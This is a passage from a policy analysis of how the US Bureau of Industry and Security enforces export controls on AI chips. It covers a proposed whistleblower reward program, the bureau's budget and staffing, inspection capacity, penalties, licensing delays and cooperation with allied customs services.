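The bill's anonymity rules may be enough to protect a Taiwanese engineer or a Singaporean accountant who reports a violation, and supporters note that people in many countries contact the SEC. But no award can make reporting safe for someone in China, where telling the US government how a company gets its chips could be a serious crime and the Ministry of State Security reportedly helps companies get them.

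BIS also can't always keep an informant's identity confidential. It may have to reveal the identity to the accused company in a public case, and may share it with foreign police under whatever assurances it considers appropriate. Those assurances may not protect the informant if the smuggler has friends in the local police.

The protection against retaliation is probably weak outside the United States as well. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC program's protection did not cover a Taiwanese compliance officer at a Siemens subsidiary in China, who said the company had fired him for reporting corruption. The new bill does not clearly extend its protection to foreign workplaces, so a court might read it the same way.

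Most reports will therefore probably come from people outside China, including those who have left the country. These reports would still be useful because many people in Southeast Asia handle smuggled chips before they reach the mainland.

### Whether BIS could handle the reports

A report is useful only if someone investigates it, and BIS has few investigators. The bill would allow reports about every kind of export violation, so investigators would have to look for chip cases among reports about aircraft parts and machine tools. If BIS received 1,000 reports a year, it would have to assess about four every working day to meet the 60-day deadline. Grunewald warns that slow payments have weakened other reward programs, because few people will risk their careers for money that might arrive in a decade.

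IAPS replies that whistleblowers would bring better leads as well as more of them. One report with invoices and messages could save months of work. IAPS also notes that BIS's funding has grown recently and argues that the program would pay for itself.

The program could eventually pay for itself, but the first years would be difficult. IAPS expects the penalties that BIS already collects to support the program's growth within one or two years. Under both bills, however, the new fund would receive only fines from cases that depended on whistleblowers, so BIS would have to pay the early costs from its existing budget. The SEC's fund, by contrast, can also draw on penalties from ordinary cases when it runs low.

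Letting BIS keep more of the fines would help, but it might encourage BIS to pursue cases for money, so IAPS wants Congress to limit the fund to paying for awards and the program's work. This seems sensible, as long as Congress pays for the first investigators separately.

### Proving what a company knew

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only for willful violations. BIS can impose civil fines more easily, but Grunewald says it is reportedly reluctant to do so without evidence that the company knew what was happening. A company that sold 500 servers to a suspicious buyer can often say that the buyer deceived it.

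The best argument for paying insiders is that they can provide evidence that trade data cannot, such as an email showing what a sales director knew. Such evidence matters even more under the November rule on remote access, because a supplier needs a license only if it knows that the data center will serve Chinese firms.

Compliance staff often have the best evidence of what a company knew, but they may have to wait 120 days after reporting a violation internally before they can collect an award. In the Supermicro case, the network allegedly moved about $250 million of servers into China each month. At that rate, it would move $1 billion of servers in 120 days. The waiting period has an exception for "significant financial harm", which suits securities fraud better than smuggling, because smuggling endangers national security but may make the company money. An exception for harm to national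 security would let compliance staff report sooner without losing the award.

### False reports and staged crimes

Rewards could attract invented or exaggerated accusations, and employees might bypass their company's own compliance office. The bill discourages false reports through its perjury requirement and lets BIS ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible. IAPS adds that three quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal year 2021 first tried to report the problem internally.

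Staging a violation to collect the reward would usually lose money. If the conspirators were fined $10 million, the accomplice who reported them would get at most $3 million. The scheme is profitable only if someone else pays the fine, as when an employee tricks an employer into an illegal sale. Grunewald knows of no such case in other successful programs.

### Illegal renting and proxy fabrication

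Rewards might work better against illegal renting than against smuggling. A data center operator has buildings, contracts and a need for more chips, so BIS could collect a fine from it more easily than from a broker. The operator's staff may also notice that a supposedly Singaporean customer's engineers all work in Beijing. A Chinese developer's engineers would know if the company was secretly training one model on many small clusters. Some large Chinese technology companies employ engineers in Singapore and California, where reporting is much safer than in China.

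However, BIS can fine an operator only for breaking a valid rule, and its authority over rentals that began before November 2026 is uncertain. The pending defense bill may help. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld, says it would make the Commerce Department require a license for remote access itself. A whistleblower could then report an unlicensed rental without having to show when or why the chips were shipped.

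Proxy fabrication offers the largest potential awards, because foundries are rich and the orders they fill are very large. If TSMC paid a $1 billion fine over the chips it made for Huawei, a 30% award would be $300 million. Grunewald estimates that an insider who had reported the scheme halfway through could have received more than $150 million. An award that size would be a strong incentive for an engineer at the front company, who would be more likely than the foundry's staff to know where the chips were going.

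But TSMC does not appear to have paid a fine, so an insider who reported the scheme would so far have received nothing. The bill also rewards only individuals, so TechInsights, the company whose teardown exposed the scheme, could not have claimed an award. Its engineers might have qualified, but only if they had reported the scheme to BIS before TSMC did.

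## What a larger Bureau of Industry and Security could do

Someone at BIS has to follow up each lead, whether it comes from an insider, a customs record or a bank. The Trump administration has asked Congress to nearly double the agency's budget for fiscal 2027, mostly to hire investigators. More investigators would probably catch more smugglers. But auditors have found that BIS loses track of inspections it has already ordered, and critics doubt that its leaders would use the extra staff.

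### How BIS enforces export controls

Licensing officers at BIS decide applications together with the Defense, Energy and State departments. Special agents, who have law enforcement powers, investigate violations, and analysts search trade data for suspicious shipments. *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that 57% of the positions BIS gained between 2013 and 2024 went to a newer office that protects American communications technology from foreign threats. The agency's overall growth therefore overstates the growth in its export enforcement staff.

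Export control officers at American embassies and consulates make most of the end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. An analyst picks a risky shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits to check that the goods are there and that the company is using them as it promised. The result is "favorable" if all is well, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer cannot complete the check, perhaps because the company has no office at its address. An unfavorable result should lead to an investigation. BIS should put the company on an internal watch list if the result is unfavorable or unverified.

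Advance notice of an inspection matters more for AI servers than for a machine tool bolted to a factory floor, because a data center that has sold some of its servers could use the time to borrow others. According to the House Select Committee on China, prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived auditors with dummy servers and fabricated documents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish a violation with a warning letter, a civil fine or a ban on receiving American exports. It refers criminal cases to the Justice Department. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, and the bureau completed 53 civil actions, detained 705 shipments and seized 232. Little of this enforcement concerned chips. The convictions include cases about guns sent to Mexico, stolen vehicles and drones for drug smugglers.

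### Budget and staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Senate appropriators proposed only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026), giving BIS about two fifths of the increase it wanted.

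The administration then asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee how this would change enforcement:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement branch | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

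The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). A summary by the committee's Democrats shows the full $450 million for BIS. The bill also had to pass the full House and the Senate. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but agencies normally run on about the previous year's money until Congress passes a final bill.

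These are positions, and some may be empty. GAO counted 52 vacancies among 585 funded positions at the end of fiscal 2024, or 9%. That count predates large staff cuts across the government. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July 2026 letter that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20% of its staff, and asked how many people had left BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS says it has greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026, so the vacancies may now be mostly elsewhere in the agency.

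### The work the November rule adds

**Inspections.** BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and officers abroad made about 1,620 of them (88%). If all 25 overseas posts were filled, each officer made an average of about 65 checks. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, BIS made 2,988 checks with only 11 officers abroad. If those officers also made 88% of the checks, each averaged about 120 a year. An officer can therefore probably make 65 to 120 ordinary checks a year.

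The number of data centers that need checking is harder to estimate. Chinese firms rent roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents outside the United States, which would amount to 24 clusters the size of Tencent's in Japan or about 156 the size of ByteDance's in Norway. BIS would also want to visit some data centers whose operators claim to have no Chinese customers, especially in the five countries that now require licenses.

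If *S* is the number of sites, *v* the visits to each per year, *w* the number of ordinary checks that take as long as one data center visit, and *k* the ordinary checks an officer can make in a year, then:

officers needed = *S* × *v* × *w* / *k*

| Inspection program | Sites | Visits per year | Ordinary checks per visit | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Medium | 200 | 2 | 3 | 10 to 18 |
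| Heavy | 400 | 2 | 5 | 33 to 62 |

These estimates rest on guessed inputs, but they show how much the budget request matters. The medium program would take between 40% and 74% of the time of the 25 officials now abroad, who must also check aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else BIS controls. With 65 officials, it would take between 15% and 28%. The heavy program is impossible with the current staff and would take at least half of the larger staff's time.

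An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If 10% of the chips are gone, an inspector who looks for 30 chosen at random from a list of serial numbers will find at least one missing 96% of the time. At Megaspeed, where Nvidia's first count was 37% short of the reported imports, a sample of ten would have revealed a missing chip 99% of the time. But this works only if the inspector picks the chips and the operator opens every box, which Megaspeed reportedly did not want to do. A chip in the right rack may also be serving a hidden Chinese customer. To find that customer, investigators need contracts, payment records and network data, which take much longer to examine than serial numbers.

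**Licenses.** BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025. Its licensing branch had 218 positions in fiscal 2024, so if that number has not changed, each application gets at most about a day and a half of one employee's time. An application from a Malaysian cloud company with investors in three countries will take far longer. If the rule brings in 1,000 such applications a year and each takes ten days, BIS will need about 45 more people, equal to a fifth of the branch's 218 positions. If it brings in 300 and each takes five days, BIS will need about seven more.

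If 50 suppliers reported monthly on their license-free shipments to American companies in the five countries, BIS would receive 600 reports a year. Reading them would occupy five or six analysts, at two days per report. The reports would be useful only if those analysts compared them with other information, such as how much power each site has.

### More agents and officers abroad

The largest item in the 2027 request is $151.9 million for 290 new special agents and about 40 more officers abroad, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). That is about $460,000 per person, or more if the 290 agents include the 40 officers. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, published a letter urging Congress to grant the whole increase, and CNAS backed the previous year's request. Kessler says BIS enforcement is "spread too thin," with more cases and leads than agents can handle.

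The best evidence that more checks would catch more violators comes from Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine, BIS nearly tripled its checks on goods that might be going to Russia or Belarus:

| Fiscal year | Checks | Unfavorable | Unverified | Share with a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 2 | 29 | 18% |
| 2023 | 502 | 36 | 65 | 20% |

BIS did more checks in 2023 than in 2022 and found slightly more problems per visit. The share of checks with signs of an actual violation rose from 1% to 7%. If BIS had already been checking all the worst companies in 2022, the extra checks should have found fewer problems per visit. The increase may partly reflect better targeting or more companies trading with Russia, but further inspections would probably still have been useful.

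If 40 more officers each made 65 to 120 checks a year, BIS would complete 2,600 to 4,800 more checks annually. If 5.6% of those checks had unfavorable results, matching the two-year average, officers would find signs of a violation about 150 to 270 more times a year. Only some of these would involve chips.

The timing of checks may matter as much as the number. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 came before BIS issued a license. The rest came after shipment, when a smuggler may already have sold the goods. BIS must now license chips for five more countries, so it can inspect a buyer's building and power supply before the supplier ships the chips. The House Select Committee on China describes a case from March 2026 in which three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers worth $170 million through Thai front companies. A visit to those companies could have shown, at little expense,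 whether they had anywhere to put the servers.

More officers would help much less inside China. The committee quotes lawmakers who say that Chinese authorities must approve inspections in advance, which can take months, and that security personnel escort the inspectors.

It is unclear why BIS needs 669 enforcement positions rather than 500 or 1,000. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016 and could not show the analysis behind its yearly staffing requests. Kessler testified that the enforcement branch should be "orders of magnitude larger," but 669 positions would little more than double it.

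Cases opened by new agents will also take years to close. According to the audit of the Russia cases, BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case. It had closed seven of the 290 cases it opened on Russia and Belarus during the audit period. An agent who starts work in 2027 may disrupt a smuggling network that year, but a fine or conviction could easily come after 2030.

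### Better data and more analysts

BIS could catch more violators with its present staff if it tracked its work better. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 through 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open for months or years, including 23 that officers had never carried out, and managers learned of the problem only from the auditors. In 13 other cases, the results were bad but BIS had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list.

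The auditors found the same weakness in checks related to Russia. Analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets. One looked at shipments from the past year and another went back five years, and most analysts did not know about or use the agency's written priorities. For seven of the 157 checks the auditors examined closely, nobody could find any documents. BIS had promised better procedures after a similar audit in 2020.

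The auditors also stress that BIS checks less than 1% of exports to China. This criticism is weaker than it sounds because, as BIS replied, most American exports are goods like farm products that it does not control or has no reason to inspect. The number of powerful chip shipments it checks is the figure that matters, and neither audit includes it.

The 2027 request includes 57 more enforcement analysts. New software would probably cost much less. In its 2025 budget, BIS asked for $3.5 million to begin modernizing its computer systems, less than the cost of ten new agents. BIS has told the auditors that it is already working on automated tools but needs funding for them.

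To give those analysts better data, CNAS proposes that BIS require companies to notify it whenever they export, reexport or resell a controlled chip, which CNAS believes BIS could do under existing law. An analyst could then add up the chips a company had bought and compare the total with its electricity supply. In the Supermicro case, a simple program could have flagged Company-1, which allegedly bought far more servers than it could run. Smugglers will not report their own sales, but officers could use the notifications to identify the last recorded buyer of missing chips and visit its premises. CNAS also wants BIS and the intelligence agencies to set up a joint team on chip smuggling.

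These improvements should come before most of the hiring, or at least alongside it, because another 3,000 checks will accomplish little if nobody acts on the results.

### Penalties and deterrence

BIS says penalties from its cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the increase depends on very few cases. In 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Civil penalties reached $258 million in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, but $252 million of that came from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. BIS fined Applied Materials the legal maximum, so it is willing to impose the maximum on at least some companies that can pay.

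Neither company was accused of smuggling AI chips. The main threat to people who do smuggle them is prosecution. In Operation Gatekeeper, one defendant has pleaded guilty and prosecutors have charged two others over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Warehouse workers allegedly relabeled the chips with a made-up brand name, "SANDKYAN," and declared them as adapters.

A rough calculation suggests that the risk of a fine is still too low to make smuggling unprofitable. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the network sent over 70,000 H100-equivalents to China, and Operation Gatekeeper adds about 4,000, assuming $40,000 per chip. Together these are about 11% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, or around 1% without the Supermicro case. Smugglers would break even on average if their chance of a maximum fine were between one in six and one in four, so smuggling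 would still have been profitable even if every charge had led to such a fine.

The threat of prison may deter smugglers whom police can arrest, and gray-market prices jumped after the Supermicro charges, which suggests that the 2026 crackdown had some effect. But higher prices also make smuggling more profitable for those who continue.

The House Select Committee on China wants Congress to raise civil and criminal penalties. It also wants chief executives to certify high-risk license applications personally, with penalties for knowing or reckless false statements. If Congress doubled the maximum civil fine to four times the value of a sale, a smaller chance of having to pay it, between one in twelve and one in eight, would be enough to deter a smuggler. In theory, that would have the same effect as catching twice as many smugglers, at almost no cost to the government. In practice, it would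 mainly influence server makers and large cloud companies, because a higher maximum would not deter shell companies that already cannot pay the current one.

Giving BIS more time to bring cases might help more than enlarging it. BIS has five years to bring charges and often needs four or five to finish a case, so a violation that takes two years to discover may go unpunished. Sheppard Mullin reports that David Peters, who leads BIS's enforcement branch, supports extending the limit to ten years.

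#### Whether agents pay for themselves

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He has said that agents bring in between 3 and 10 times their cost each year. Penalties in 2025 were 2.7 times the enforcement branch's 2026 budget of $122 million, while penalties in 2024 were 13% of it. Average penalties over several years could still exceed the branch's cost, but that depends on whether those years include a settlement as large as Applied Materials'.

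Fines are also a poor measure of enforcement against smuggling. An officer who stops a shipment before it leaves Malaysia may prevent more harm than one who fines the seller three years later, but may bring in no money. If BIS has to justify its budget through fines, it will be tempted to pursue large American companies for old sales and leave the brokers alone.

### Help from allied customs services

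Local police and customs officers can search a warehouse without arranging a visit through an embassy. In the Singapore server case of February 2025, police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. BIS had 11 officers worldwide shortly before the raids and could not have carried them out on its own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that recent trade agreements require several countries to align their export controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement. In the November rule, BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. That threat is credible against Malaysia and Thailand because they want to build data centers. It is less credible against Japan or Taiwan, where Pilz expects smuggling to move, because the United States needs both of them to keep chipmaking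 equipment and advanced chips away from China.

Foreign police can help at very little cost to the American budget, but they have their own priorities and need information to act on. Allied customs officers can stop a suspicious server only if someone has told them which company to look for. That is another reason for the bureau to spend on analysts and on officers who know the local police.

### Whether BIS would use the money

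BIS has failed to take some steps that would have required very little money. According to Warren's letter, BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 9, 2025, and late July 2026, after adding 465 entries in 2023. The letter cites a Reuters report that the administration held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek. Once a company's file is ready, listing it requires little more than a decision. BIS also suspended the ownership rule it had already issued, as part of the trade truce with China.

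Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and some of her evidence comes from anonymous officials. But the dates of the listings and the suspension are public, and they support the objection that trade talks can override enforcement. Hiring more agents cannot fix that, and it might add to the frustration if they build cases against Chinese companies that the White House then decides to leave alone.

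The administration has done better on fines and prosecutions, which have increased sharply. These mostly affect American companies and individual smugglers, so they cause less trouble in talks with Beijing. Extra agents would therefore probably be most useful against brokers and server makers, and least useful against large Chinese buyers.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which makes it harder to predict how BIS will enforce it. BIS's leaders may not have wanted the rule and may enforce it half-heartedly, for example by approving most license applications. Or more powerful officials may now want enforcement and push BIS to act. The Megaspeed listing a few days later fits the more hopeful reading, but it came when Nvidia was getting unusual public attention. A better test will be whether BIS punishes a large operator that keeps serving Chinese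 customers without a license after February 17.

### Licensing delays

BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, compared with 38 in 2023, according to Warren, and 60 in 2024, according to BIS. Most of the slowdown therefore happened before the present administration took office. But these averages cover only completed applications, and exporters have complained that BIS has held others indefinitely. BIS also completed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023.

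The 2027 request would do little about this. It includes 38 engineers and technical experts for the licensing branch, but mainly to support enforcement cases, and Sheppard Mullin found nothing in it to reduce the backlog. Powers (2026) adds in the CSIS article *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while it emphasizes enforcement. A company that cannot get answers is more likely to break a rule by accident or give up a lawful sale.

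Licensing delays could affect data centers within weeks. At the 2025 average processing time, an operator that applies after December 17 will still be waiting for an answer on February 17. If it then cuts off its Chinese customers to be safe, they will lose access to chips that BIS would eventually have let them rent, and some may look for smuggled ones. Hiring more licensing officers would help prevent this and would probably cost much less than catching the smugglers later.
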